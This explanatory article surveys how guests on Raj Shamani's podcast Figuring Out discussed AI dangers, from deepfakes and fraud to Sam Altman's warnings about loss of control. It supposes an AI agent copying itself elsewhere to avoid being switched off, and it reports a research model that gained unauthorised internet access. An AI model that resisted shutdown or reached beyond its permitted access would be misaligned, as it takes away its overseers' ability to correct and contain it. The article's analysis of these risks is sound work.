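# The dangers and long-term risks of AI on Raj Shamani's podcast Figuring Out

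## What is Figuring Out, and whom does it reach?

*Figuring Out* (FO) is an Indian interview podcast that the entrepreneur Raj Shamani hosts on YouTube, Spotify and other platforms. It usually covers business and self-improvement, but since mid-2023 some guests have also talked about artificial intelligence and its risks, from fake images and fraud to machines that people can no longer control. On 3 November 2026 Shamani published an interview with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Later that month his channel became the most-subscribed podcast channel on YouTube.

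Shamani was born in 1997 in Indore, in central India. At 16, after his father had a health scare, he began helping in the family's chemical-trading business. He learned from YouTube videos how to make dishwashing liquid and sold it door to door. Two earlier podcasts failed. *He started a podcast to meet billionaires* (Sataua, 2026), a Fortune profile, dates the launch of *Figuring Out* to December 2020, while the Indian trade outlet Storyboard18 gives 2021. At first he recorded in his bedroom, under a blanket to reduce the echo. His company now has nearly 200 employees.

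In *Raj Shamani's Figuring Out*, the show's listing on the podcast app Castbox, Shamani tells listeners that the next ten years will be a golden age for India and that they will miss its opportunities unless they prepare. The guests have included Bill Gates, the French president Emmanuel Macron, an army officer who discussed weapons and war, and a yoga teacher who discussed hair loss. People who follow the show to prepare for these opportunities want to know what to do next, but no single listener can do much about some of the dangers guests discuss.

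### How the interviews work

FO 209, the episode with the army officer, is short for the show at 57 minutes. One 2025 interview lasted more than four hours. Sataua reports that before a recording, Shamani's team uses AI to study what the audience wants, choose topics and vet possible guests. The team then gives him a research brief of 30 to 40 pages and roughly 100 suggested questions. The team records about 200 episodes a year and publishes around 150.

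It also runs experiments on the host. Sataua writes that in one of them, people tended to stop watching if Shamani talked more than the guest in the first seven minutes. He now begins with a brief question and lets the guest talk. This finding gives a commercial reason for a manner that critics attribute to deference, but it applies only to the opening of an episode and is no reason to avoid pressing a guest later.

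Every episode comes with show notes, the publisher's written description, often with a timed list of chapters. The notes for the episode with the yoga teacher, Hansaji Yogendra, which the catalogue site MyPodcastData reproduces, run from "Reason behind falling sick easily" to the benefits of waking before sunrise. Published transcripts of the show are scarce, so for many episodes such a list is the main written record. It shows what subjects came up and when, but not what opinions were expressed. A chapter called "Hair thinning" could contain a remedy or a denial that one exists, and a chapter title about AI taking over is just as ambiguous.

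### Languages

Shamani mostly speaks Hinglish, the everyday mix of Hindi and English, with Indian guests, and English with foreign guests such as Altman and Gates. The division is not strict. Vijay Mallya, a fugitive businessman, spoke largely in English but used a Hindi word to make the point that mattered most to him. The commentator Vivek Kaul, in The News Minute's *Vijay Mallya’s 4.3 hour spin job*, quoted him as asking "where is the 'chori'?", meaning the theft.

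The team distributes conversations in Hindi, English and Spanish, and cuts clips for particular countries and even particular American states, according to Sataua. Inquisitr's *Raj Shamani's Figuring Out passes Joe Rogan as YouTube's most-subscribed podcast* (2026) reports that Shamani credits much of the show's growth abroad to YouTube's auto-dubbing, which generates a translated voice track. Two people can therefore watch the same interview and hear different words. The difference between "could" and "will" matters a great deal in claims about AI risk, so a quotation from a dubbed track has to be checked against the original recording.

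### The size of the audience

The show has grown fast. It had more than 11 million YouTube subscribers in June 2025, according to Storyboard18. That December, it came first in India in Spotify Wrapped, the streaming service's yearly ranking. Storyboard18's *Raj Shamani becomes India’s No. 1 podcaster, beats Joe Rogan, global heavyweights* (2025) reported that Shamani announced the result on Instagram with a screenshot of the top ten.

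On 13 November 2026, Shamani's team announced 22 million YouTube subscribers, compared with 21.9 million for Steven Bartlett's *The Diary of a CEO* and 21.2 million for *The Joe Rogan Experience*. The announcement (Podnews, *Figuring Out with Raj Shamani becomes first podcast in the world*, 2026) also put the year's gain at 8 million, which implies about 14 million at the start of 2026. By 30 November the channel had reached 23 million. Subscribers outside India make up 22% of the total, up from roughly 3%, by Shamani's account. That leaves about 17 million of the 22 million in India.

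Which podcast ranks first depends on the measure. Bartlett had himself passed Rogan only at the start of November, by 21.3 million to 21.2 million. PodSubs' *The Diary Of A CEO passes Joe Rogan* (2026) pointed out that this was his company's own comparison of public counts, which YouTube rounds. Shamani doesn't lead either of two rankings based on American audiences. YouTube's annual ranking, by watch time in the United States, has Rogan second behind *The MeidasTouch Podcast*. Edison Research, which ranks podcasts by listening, has Rogan first in that country.

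None of these figures measures how many people heard a given episode about AI. A YouTube subscription is free, covers the whole channel and lasts until the subscriber cancels it. Prompting viewers can also raise the number of subscribers without any increase in viewing. In one of the experiments that Sataua describes, the team asked viewers to subscribe right after the episode's trailer, which more than doubled the rate of new subscriptions, from one per 537 views to one per 232.

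A single episode's audience can be far larger or smaller than the show's subscriber count. The Mallya interview drew about 20 million views within four days, when the channel had some 11 million subscribers, and The Free Press Journal later reported more than 26 million views. On Castbox, by contrast, the show has 26,832 subscribers and 188,710 plays across 505 episodes, or about 374 plays per episode, which is less than 1.5% of its subscriber count there. Castbox accounts for a tiny share of the audience, and its users may behave differently from YouTube's, but the gap is wide enough that "23 million subscribers" can't be read as "23 million people heard the warning".

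The team's figure of 1.4 billion monthly views "across platforms" is also a poor guide to the show's audience. Shamani's main YouTube channel had about 2.7 billion views in total by the time it reached 23 million subscribers, so most of the monthly 1.4 billion must come from elsewhere, presumably from short clips. Watching a half-minute clip of Altman counts as one view, the same as watching the full interview. An AI episode's own view count is a better measure of its reach, ideally alongside its average watch time, which YouTube shows to the channel's owner but not to the public.

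This mostly Indian audience's AI habits are easier to establish than its opinions of AI. Altman told Shamani that India had overtaken the United States as ChatGPT's largest market. That is good evidence that the audience is familiar with AI, but weak evidence that it is confident about it, since a person can use a chatbot every day and still dread what it will do to their job.

### Guests who go unchallenged

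The most common complaint about Shamani is that he lets guests tell their own story. This criticism peaked with his June 2025 interview with Mallya, the former head of Kingfisher Airlines, which Shamani presented as Mallya's first media interview in nine years. Mallya had left India in March 2016, and the government put his debt to state-owned banks at 81.91 billion rupees (8,191 crore) at the end of that year. In the 258-minute interview, he denied committing fraud or fleeing India and blamed much of the airline's collapse on the 2008 financial crisis.

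Kaul's criticism is more useful than most because he names the questions Shamani didn't ask. India's Enforcement Directorate, which investigates financial crime, alleges that Kingfisher diverted at least 3,547 crore rupees of its bank loans. The agency says most of that went out through inflated bills for leasing aircraft, and another 45 crore paid for a corporate jet that only Mallya used. On the show, Mallya responded to the laundering charge by asking, "Did I steal it? Did I fund my lifestyle with it?" Kaul wrote that Shamani made the interview easy for Mallya by not taking him through the details.

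Some disputed claims were harder to refute. Mallya said the banks had recovered 14,100 crore rupees from him, more than double the judgment debt of 6,203 crore. Storyboard18 reported that the lenders contest this. But the finance ministry's annual report puts the property restored to the banks at about 14,100 crore. Kaul, who also cites a newspaper report that 7,000 crore was still unpaid, could not reconcile the two figures and asked the government to explain. A well-briefed host could have raised the conflict but could hardly have resolved it on air. Outlook Business' *What Vijay Mallya Claimed in His Podcast* compared his statements with court orders and public documents, but only after the episode had been online for days and millions had watched it.

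According to Storyboard18's summary, Shamani replied that his team had prepared by reviewing media reports, Mallya's past statements, and timelines of the business and the court cases, and that viewers should verify the claims themselves.

That answer would be less convincing for an interview about AI. Viewers who doubt Mallya can look up a court order, but they have no such record to check when a guest says that superhuman machines are five years away or that a company has the risks under control. They depend much more on the host to ask how the guest knows. The comparison is limited, because Mallya was defending himself against criminal charges, and a researcher who warns about voice-cloning fraud has no such case to argue. The head of an AI company, with products to sell and regulators to reassure, is closer to Mallya's position. The 2025 episode is a reason to check whether Shamani asked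 follow-up questions in each AI interview.

A second row broke out in late September 2025, over an episode with Umar Punjabi, a 21-year-old currency trader who calls himself a millionaire. Social media users accused Punjabi of scamming Indian traders and Shamani of taking money for the appearance. BuzzInContent (2025) reported these allegations without evidence for either. Shamani deleted the episode and later wrote on Instagram, "The more you win, the more people misunderstand you", which did not address either charge. The notes to *Raj Shamani*, an undated interview with South Asian Trailblazers, list among its topics why he turns down guests who offer "insane money".

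The deletion also means that the public catalogue is not a full record of what guests have told Shamani. In April 2025 the maker of Dettol, an antiseptic, sued him and a dermatologist who had called the product a "floor cleaner" on the show, and both told the Delhi High Court that they were willing to remove the remarks. The same year, the actor Anupam Kher complained that a podcaster had cut his advice about staying humble. The Free Press Journal noted that Kher named nobody, though many viewers took him to mean Shamani. Roughly 50 recordings a year never come out. A guest may therefore have warned about AI even if the published episode contains no warning.

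### The vocabulary of AI risk

"The dangers of AI" covers very different things, which a few terms help to distinguish. Near-term harm is damage that AI already does or could soon do, such as intrusive surveillance by cameras that recognise every face in a street. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI for bad ends, such as a gang that has a chatbot write thousands of fraudulent messages, each tailored to its victim. A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or voice recording that passes for a real person or event. These terms can overlap. A phone call in which a daughter's cloned voice begs her parents for money involves a deepfake, misuse and near-term harm.

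Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This can happen without any criminal involvement. For example, an AI agent told to keep a service running might copy itself to other computers before its operators can switch it off. The worry grows as systems become more capable, so it often comes up together with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Chess programs already beat every human player, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in scientific research, business strategy and persuading people.

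Two further terms describe how bad an outcome is, whatever its cause. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or the world, such as a pandemic from a virus designed with AI's help. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic, but it would be existential only if the survivors could never recover. Misuse and loss of control could each lead to either outcome. A guest may call both deepfake fraud and extinction "dangerous" and, without contradiction, regard the fraud as certain and extinction as very unlikely.

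## Which AI dangers did guests discuss from 2023 to mid-2026?

In the summer of 2023, *Figuring Out* published two episodes whose titles played on fear of AI. "Scared of AI? Watch This Podcast" (FO 100) came out on 24 June, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and featured Rajiv Makhni, a technology journalist and former managing editor at the broadcaster NDTV. "Danger Of Future AI Technologies" (FO 112) followed on 5 August with Srikanth Velamakanni, who runs the AI company Fractal. The chapter lists for both episodes give the subjects but not the guests' answers.

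### Two episodes from the summer of 2023

The first half of Makhni's 58-minute episode covers other topics, including Indian gadget brands, his years at NDTV and what makes a good device. AI comes up at 30:32, in a chapter on its uses in daily life that runs for almost 14 minutes, the longest in the episode. The chapter "Scary Future Of AI?" starts only at 44:27 and lasts 12 minutes 3 seconds, or 21% of the episode.

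The episode notes for Figuring Out's *Scared of AI?* (2023) include the question "AI Se Darna Chahiye Kya?", Hindi for "Should we be afraid of AI?" They also advertise "the magic of AI in computers" and a surprise from ChatGPT. That sounds more like reassurance than alarm, but the team wrote the notes to attract listeners, so they are weak evidence of how Makhni answered the question.

The episode also had a commercial partner. Its notes link to a page about Ryzen AI, a line of laptop processors from the American chipmaker AMD with built-in hardware for running AI. The link's tracking tags name a campaign for India in the second quarter of 2023 and include the word "KOLCollaboration". KOL stands for "key opinion leader", a marketing term for someone whose following can help promote a product. A chapter called "What Is A Processor?" comes just before the two on AI. AMD would presumably rather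 have listeners curious about AI than frightened of it, so the link is a reason to check Makhni's exact words before counting the episode as a warning. It doesn't show that AMD chose the questions or approved the answers.

Velamakanni also had a business interest. Fractal sells AI that helps with business decisions, and its customers included more than 100 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, according to the notes to FO 52, an earlier Figuring Out episode with him. By the time he returned for FO 112, the dangers of AI had become a subject of public debate. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

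Four consecutive chapters of FO 112 deal with danger:

| Start | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 18:01 | "Isn't Chatgpt scary?" | 3 min 51 s |
| 21:52 | Fake photos of Donald Trump's arrest | 1 min 50 s |
| 23:42 | "Dangers of AI" | 4 min 46 s |
| 28:28 | Keeping AI from getting too powerful | 3 min 52 s |

"Isn't Chatgpt scary?" is a leading question if Shamani asked it in those words, but whoever wrote the chapter list may have made the wording more pointed. The question was about ChatGPT in mid-2023, when it mostly answered typed prompts. Whatever Velamakanni answered, applying it to current systems would require a new argument.

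The Trump chapter, the shortest of the four at less than two minutes, has the most specific subject. It presumably refers to pictures that Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, made with the image generator Midjourney in March 2023, before prosecutors had charged Trump with any crime. Higgins posted them openly as his own creations, and they reached millions of people on Twitter. A deepfake can therefore do harm even without a malicious author, because a single person can repost the picture without the explanation.

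The chapter closest to loss of control is about keeping AI from getting too powerful, which could mean several things. Velamakanni may have discussed limits on what developers build, ways to switch a system off, or laws that stop a few companies from owning all the best systems. Such laws would limit the power of AI's owners rather than of the AI itself, so discussing only them would not tell listeners whether people can correct an AI that resists correction.

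Together the four chapters last 14 minutes 19 seconds. That is at most 44% of the episode, because the conversation continues past 32:20, where a chapter on the Indian army begins. Their share would be 25% if FO 112 ran as long as FO 100, and 20% if it ran as long as Velamakanni's earlier episode, which lasted a little over 73 minutes. Since more than half of the conversation is left for other subjects, danger is more prominent in the title than in the chapter list.

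These sums are rough. Each chapter runs until the next title begins, even if the speakers change the subject, and the times count jokes the same as careful argument and don't separate the host's talk from the guest's. Chapters with neutral titles may also discuss danger. The army chapter, for example, could be about autonomous weapons, in which case the share should be higher, or about how the army uses software to manage its supplies.

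FO 52 has the same guest as FO 112. Its chapter "Risks of technology world can face" lasts 12 minutes 30 seconds, nearly as long as the four danger chapters in FO 112 combined. Although the heading covers technology in general, not only AI, the comparison suggests that by August 2023 the show had changed how it presented risk more than how much time it spent on it.

The earlier episode was mainly about work. Its notes begin with how AI "will replace all the jobs" and how to fight that, which assumes the most extreme forecast is correct. The chapter on whether AI is "eating all our jobs" lasts about five minutes, and the next, on how to learn about AI, lasts seven. The guest names a threat and then tells listeners which skill to learn, a natural approach for a show about getting ahead. This approach suits threats to a person's job much better than it suits fake photographs that are widely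 believed.

### Fakes, fraud and surveillance

Deepfakes came up four months after FO 112, in FO 149, published on 16 December 2023. The episode was a second conversation with Srijan Pal Singh, who had worked with the rocket scientist and former Indian president A. P. J. Abdul Kalam. Its title mentions terrorism, India's Chandrayaan-3 moon mission, nuclear fusion and Kalam, but not AI. According to the notes that My Podcast Data reproduces, the episode also included "a detailed discussion on Deep fake AI" and how India could deal with it.

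The timing makes sense, since a deepfake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna had caused an outcry in India a month earlier. The wording treats deepfakes as a problem for the country and not just for individuals. Viewers can learn to doubt a strange video, but only a government or a platform can force someone to take it down. The notes do not record what Singh proposed, and the published list of chapter times is blank, so it is unknown how much of the 83-minute episode this "detailed" discussion took up. The episode also shows that a search by title can miss relevant discussions, and other guests may have talked about AI's dangers in episodes labelled as something else.

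None of the chapter titles in FO 265, *What Is Dark Web, Internet, Hacking Your Phone & Cyber Frauds*, mentions AI, although the episode's subject seems a natural fit for a warning about AI scams. Shamani's guest was Saket Modi, co-founder of the security company Safe, and the episode probably dates from the autumn of 2024, judging by its episode number. The chapters range from what Safe does to what happens when hackers break into a bank. Fraud and hacking get less than five minutes under their own heading, while the safety of public Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking gets 14 minutes 28 seconds, more than a quarter of the episode.

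Viewers can change those settings the same evening, and location tracking is a real surveillance risk with or without AI. But switching off Bluetooth doesn't protect against a caller who has cloned a relative's voice. People can guard against that by hanging up and ringing the relative's usual number, or by agreeing on a family password in advance. Modi may have given similar advice in the chapter on fraud, but the headings alone don't confirm it.

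Later evidence supports the general worry about fraud. UN News (2026) described scammers, trapped in compounds across Southeast Asia, who use AI, impersonation and other digital tools to rob people around the world. The United States alone reported losses of $10 billion in 2024 to operations based in the region. The victims included the Sawyers, a couple who both have master's degrees and long experience investing in shares. Their case suggests that educated people who pay attention can still be defrauded.

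The $10 billion, however, is an American loss from fraud of every kind, and UN News doesn't report how much of it involved AI. Measuring how far the fears of 2023 have come true in India would require official Indian figures that separate fraud using AI-made voices and faces from other fraud. That separation is hard to make even in principle, because someone who lost money to a convincing phone call often can't tell the police whether the voice came from a skilled actor or a machine.

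### Military uses

The army chapter in FO 112 is the only sign of military AI in these episodes, and only a faint one. The subject would have fit naturally in FO 239, a 90-minute interview a year later with Colonel Shivender Kanwar, a veteran of the Indian special forces. My Podcast Data lists chapters that compare Indian with American equipment and cover the weapons special forces use, but none has AI in its title.

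Indian Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal has since described the danger in a February 2026 keynote. Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026) summarises his contrast between the paper maps and slow reports of 35 years ago and operations rooms where AI analyses intelligence as it arrives. The speed puts commanders under enormous time pressure, and Shinghal called for responsible governance of military AI. An officer with seconds to decide has little chance to check a machine's recommendation and a strong temptation to approve it, so the human who formally makes the decision may have stopped correcting the system. This can happen even when the machine doesn't choose its own targets. The keynote is later context for the 2023 chapter, not evidence of what Velamakanni said in it.

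### Bill Gates on his fears

The Singju Post's transcript, *India, Billion-Dollar Business Opportunities, PM Modi & Children* (2025), dates the Bill Gates episode to 29 March 2025. Shamani asked Gates how he had foreseen epidemics. Gates replied that his warning was common knowledge among global health specialists, and that most people listened to it only after it had come true. He had wanted to prevent the pandemic. Shamani then asked whether, because of this, he feared anything today.

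Gates started with AI, which he called new territory. He hoped that people would shape it in a positive way, because something smarter than humans would change the world a great deal. He then listed about five threats and said that "shaping AI properly is at the top of that list". The others were the next pandemic, nuclear war, bioterrorism and climate change. He wanted the world to use its growing wealth and knowledge to make each less likely.

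Gates's whole answer is about 90 words long, and half of it is about AI. He listed AI alongside dangers that could all kill people on an enormous scale or upset whole societies, so he was treating it as a catastrophic risk. The list resembles the Center for AI Safety's statement, which he had signed in 2023. But he did not explain how AI would cause a catastrophe. "Shaping AI properly" could mean keeping it away from terrorists, making sure it does what its developers intend, or sharing out its benefits.

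Shamani didn't ask which, and instead asked, "Do you have any personal fear?" Gates talked about the day when his mind would weaken and he would no longer want to pick up a 500-page book. Shamani then asked several questions about ageing. Gates's pandemic warning, which had just come up, rested on what a whole community of experts already knew. It would have been better to ask whether there was a similar consensus about AI or whether this was his own judgement. The answer would have helped viewers decide how much weight to give the top item on his list.

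Elsewhere in the interview Gates was enthusiastic about AI. He said he would probably found an AI company if he were starting out today, though he thought only two or three in 10,000 would achieve "unbelievable success". He advised young people to use AI in whatever field excited them and said that few needed to master the mathematics underneath. This enthusiasm is consistent with his fear, since someone who expects a technology to outdo human intelligence has reason both to build a business on it and to worry about it. Gates is also hardly neutral, since he co-founded Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI. That interest gives more reason to doubt his optimism than his warning, although talk of world-changing danger can also make a product sound impressive.

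Some press coverage focused on Gates's hopes for AI. Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates calls AI's potential to do this* centered on his remarks about mental health, where he thought AI companions might make up for the shortage of therapists. The headline didn't mention that he had put AI at the top of his list of threats.

### Emmanuel Macron on dependence

French President Emmanuel Macron raised a different kind of danger, that a country will have too little AI of its own. He discussed it in the technology part of *President of France on Trump, India, Modi, Tech & Future* (FO 473), an interview recorded in Mumbai and released on 19 February 2026. In the opening preview, Shamani asks why the largest technology companies are American or Chinese and where France fell short.

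Shamani did press Macron on this point. France had announced €109 billion of investment in AI infrastructure. Shamani said that €50 billion of this came from the United Arab Emirates and that the technology came from America and China, and he asked what was sovereign about that (The Singju Post, 2026). Macron replied that the data centres stand on French soil, French companies can use them, the projects bring know-how into the country, and he has guarantees that they comply with European rules. He argued that without the foreign money, France would have to buy AI services from abroad and hand over its data without any protection.

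Shamani's question was sharper than any he asked Gates about AI, perhaps because the figures could come from the research brief. Macron's fourth reason depends entirely on what the guarantees say and who enforces them, but Shamani didn't ask a follow-up question and moved on to how France could attract students and founders.

Later in the interview, Macron said dependence matters to him because citizens who rely on another country for technology or defence can vote, but their vote may decide nothing if their government has no real choice. This is a loss of control in the everyday sense, while AI researchers usually use the phrase for a system that nobody can switch off. A country that rents its AI from abroad runs a different risk, which is that somebody else could cut off its access. More data centres in France would reduce that risk but would not make an AI system any easier to switch off.

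At the AI summit in New Delhi on the day the episode came out, Macron said that protecting children from "AI and digital-related abuse" would be a priority of France's presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Says Social Media Curbs for Youth Will Be G-7 Priority* (2026) reports that he asked countries like India to support the measures. The podcast's questions about technology covered investment, talent and which invention France should bet on, but not child safety.

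### Guests known for warning of catastrophe

Apart from Singh and Kanwar, each of these guests had an AI business, a related product or an investment programme to promote, or appeared in an episode with a chipmaker's campaign link. These ties don't make their warnings false, but most of the discussion of AI risk came from people who mainly work on something else.

None of the episodes described here features the best-known public commentators on AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped to invent modern AI and now warn that it could escape human control. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence. Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari have given related warnings to large audiences. Any of them may still have appeared on the show, and confirming this would require checking each name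 against the full catalogue, for which My Podcast Data lists 569 entries. A search for an episode with Scott Galloway, an American marketing professor who often comments on technology companies, also found none, though one may exist.

A guest from that group would probably have explained how people might lose control of AI. One common argument is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal while off. A capable enough system might therefore resist correction even if nobody built it to be hostile. The notes for the 2023 episodes contain no such argument, and Gates did not offer one when Shamani asked about his fears.

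## What did Sam Altman say about AI's risks in November 2026?

In FO 583, published on 3 November 2026, Sam Altman told Shamani that AI could go "really wrong" in two ways. People could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could become far too powerful. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, published two days later, quotes him on both dangers and names Shamani's podcast as the source.

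Altman spoke of a future in which people "intentionally or accidentally sort of cede control" to systems "unbelievably more capable than we are" and can't get it back. An accidental loss might begin with a system that escapes its developers, but people could also hand over control intentionally without any system escaping. For example, government officials might let AI draft the budget because its drafts are better, then let it settle disputes between ministries, approving every step until no official understands the budget well enough to overrule it.

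Systems that far ahead of people would be superintelligence, unlike the ChatGPT that Shamani's viewers had on their phones. Altman's words are clearer than the chapter titles of Velamakanni's 2023 episode, which don't specify whether the worry was about machines or their owners. But his words describe only an outcome, and a listener would still need to know why a very capable system would keep control once people wanted to take back control.

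Concentration of power is closer to what Macron had discussed on the show, which was the position of a country that has to rent its AI from abroad. Altman's version also includes companies, so it applies to OpenAI. Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar remark by Altman about a single company controlling AI's power, and points out that OpenAI keeps its models closed. That is true of its leading models, but in 2025 it released two smaller ones that anyone can download.

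Altman could sincerely worry about companies becoming too powerful and still keep OpenAI's models closed. Publishing its best model would spread power more widely, but it would also give the model to fraudsters and hackers, and nobody could recall the copies. Still, Altman runs a leading AI company himself, so listeners could fairly ask who would be able to stop OpenAI.

TechRadar reports Altman's answer but not the question that prompted it. Shamani may have asked a broad question about fears, as he did with Gates, or a pointed one about OpenAI. Only the recording can show which he asked, what remedy Altman offered, and whether Shamani followed up.

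### What the press took from the interview

Other outlets focused on different parts of the conversation. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman tells Raj Shamani he misses anonymous coffee shop visits* (2026) was about fame and the two security guards who now sit next to him. The Malayalam-language outlet Madhyamam (2026) led with India's lead over the United States in ChatGPT use. ThePrint's headline on 5 November was "India is 'unusually positive' about AI, says Sam Altman". None of the three headlines mentioned that Altman had talked about losing control of the future.

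ThePrint's headline gives Altman's judgement of Indian opinion but not his reason for it. He had offered one explanation for public fear of AI in August, on David Senra's podcast. According to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*, he complained that the industry talks too much about extinction and lost jobs and too little about the benefits to people. He wanted companies to present AI as a source of personal freedom that could, for example, make it easier to start a small business.

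If he is right, people who have heard less of that talk should be less afraid, which could explain part of the difference between Indians and Americans. Shamani's viewers, many of whom come for business advice, are also a natural audience for the message about small businesses. But Altman's complaint to Senra was about the industry's message in general, so we can't treat it as the answer he gave Shamani about India. Public optimism also doesn't make AI easier to control.

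Altman has a commercial interest in how Indians feel about AI. OpenAI counts India among its top-priority and fastest-growing markets, Business Today's *All about Prabhjeet Singh* (2026) reported when the company hired a former Uber executive to run its Indian operations. Sellers can be expected to praise their customers, so surveys are a better guide to Indian opinion than Altman's praise for India's attitude.

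### What he had said in September and October

Altman had described the two dangers before he spoke to Shamani. On 14 September, Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* (2026) reported that he saw a "narrow middle path" between moving too quickly and letting too much power accumulate. The path is narrow because a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. If governments allowed only one closely supervised laboratory to build the most capable systems, it could move slowly, but whoever ran it would have enormous power. Letting everyone build such systems would spread power more widely, but a single careless developer could lose control of one.

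In November 2026, Sam Altman backed a slower pace for the most advanced AI but stressed that he did not want development to halt, as Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* (2026) reported. This put him at odds with President Donald Trump, who had rejected a broad slowdown because he wanted to keep America's lead over China. A day later, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. He also said the world was right to be afraid of AI but should trust the companies to handle it, according to The News International's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says world is 'right to be afraid'* (2026).

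In early October, Altman seemed more willing to accept harm from AI. He told Politico that the "world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", which Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, treated as a demand for sacrifice. By "bad things" Altman meant misuse, scams and hacks, as Revell (2026) explained in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*. Kanchwala, in *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'*, notes that Altman still rejected extreme risks, including a serious loss of control. Tangermann's headline omits this important limit.

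These statements are consistent if Altman sorts harms by whether people can recover from them. A fraud victim may lose their life savings, which is a terrible thing to accept on someone else's behalf, but the police and banks can still make the next fraud harder. After a serious loss of control, nobody could correct the mistake. His comment to Shamani about not getting control back fits this distinction.

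Altman's fear of concentrated power helps explain why he would tolerate ordinary misuse. Limiting AI to a few approved people would keep scammers from using it, but it would also give those few a great advantage over everyone else. According to Kanchwala's summary, Altman defended both the technology's benefits and "user agency", people's freedom to use it as they choose. On this reading, he accepts some fraud because wide access helps prevent one party from becoming too powerful. However, he made these points in separate interviews, so joining them into one argument takes some inference.

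The argument does not cover misuse that is itself catastrophic. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), an episode of the interview show Cheeky Pint published on 29 October, five days before the Shamani episode, Altman discussed how AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. His exchange with the host, John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, suggests that some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for about 20 years. If criminals found such a flaw before defenders could repair it, they could attack a vast number of sites at once. "Some hacks" could therefore mean anything from a stolen password to a national emergency, so a policy of accepting them needs a limit on their severity.

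His statements on the pace of development are harder to reconcile. In September he supported slowing down, but Revell reports that in October he pushed back against a call for slower development from Anthropic, a rival AI company. Kanchwala reports that he saw "a lot of daylight" between his company and Anthropic on regulation. He may have wanted developers to take more time over the most capable systems but opposed the particular rules Anthropic favoured, or he may have changed his emphasis once the debate turned to laws that would bind his own company. Shamani could have asked which developments should wait and who should decide.

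### Can companies learn from mistakes they can't undo?

Altman has long defended releasing AI in stages. In the August interview with Senra, he said that OpenAI releases each generation of models to a huge number of users as soon as it can, then watches for security holes and cases where a model doesn't do what people intended. Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a Chinese summary of the conversation, calls this iterative deployment. The method works well for ordinary faults. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, users report it and engineers make the next version safer.

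It is much less suited to the danger that Altman described to Shamani. People can learn from a failure only if they can still act on the lesson, and he described a loss of control that people can't reverse. A company could fix many small faults without learning how to prevent that. The problem is worse if a system behaves well only while people can still switch it off, because years of good behaviour would then be poor evidence of how it will behave later.

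Part of Altman's reply is that the alternative is worse. He told Senra that developers can't solve these problems by cutting themselves off from reality, and that people who predicted the end of the world should update their forecasts because it hasn't happened. He made a similar case to the American news site Axios in September, before addressing a summit of technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quotes him saying that "it has all gone quite well so far", and better than people had expected. He added that the challenge gets harder as models become more capable.

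The first part of this reply is partly persuasive. A laboratory that tested its models only in private would miss many faults that real users find within hours, and anyone who expected disaster from the chatbots of 2023 was wrong. But many of the people who warn about extinction expect it from systems well beyond human ability, and the safe use of weaker systems is little evidence against that forecast. Altman largely concedes this when he says that the challenge grows with capability.

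Since the interview, Altman has moved towards a remedy that would address the objection more directly. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* (2026) reports that in mid-November he repeated that people must stay in charge as AI grows more powerful. Webindia123's *I love people more* (2026) reported on 1 December that he had then proposed limits on how much smarter than humans superintelligent systems may become. The limits would change over time, and developers could go further only as safety measures improved. This would be safer than testing control afterwards, because people would have to show that they could control a system before anyone built a more capable one.

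Such a limit would be hard to define. AI can be far better than people at mathematics and worse at other work, so "how much smarter" has no single measure. Someone would also have to enforce the limit on every developer, including those in rival countries, and an authority strong enough to do that would hold a great deal of power. The proposal came four weeks after FO 583, so it wasn't the remedy he gave Shamani's audience.

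### The training pause and the dismissals

Shamani could have tested Altman's assurances against two recent events at OpenAI. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the episode and says that the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

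The pause supports Altman in one respect. Only days after he said that safety must set the pace, his company gave up 11 days of work on its best models. But it paused because a model had reached something it should not have been able to reach, which is a small example of the problem he described to Shamani. A host could have asked how the model got access, how long it took anyone to notice, and who has the authority to order a halt. Viewers would have learned more about loss of control from the answers than from a general statement that it would be bad.

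Altman was willing to discuss AI's risks around November 2026. His Cheeky Pint interview has an almost seven-minute chapter on sandboxing, which means running a model in a sealed computing environment that it can't leave. The show's summary describes the sandboxing of superhuman models as an unsolved safety dilemma, which is relevant when people are told to trust AI companies.

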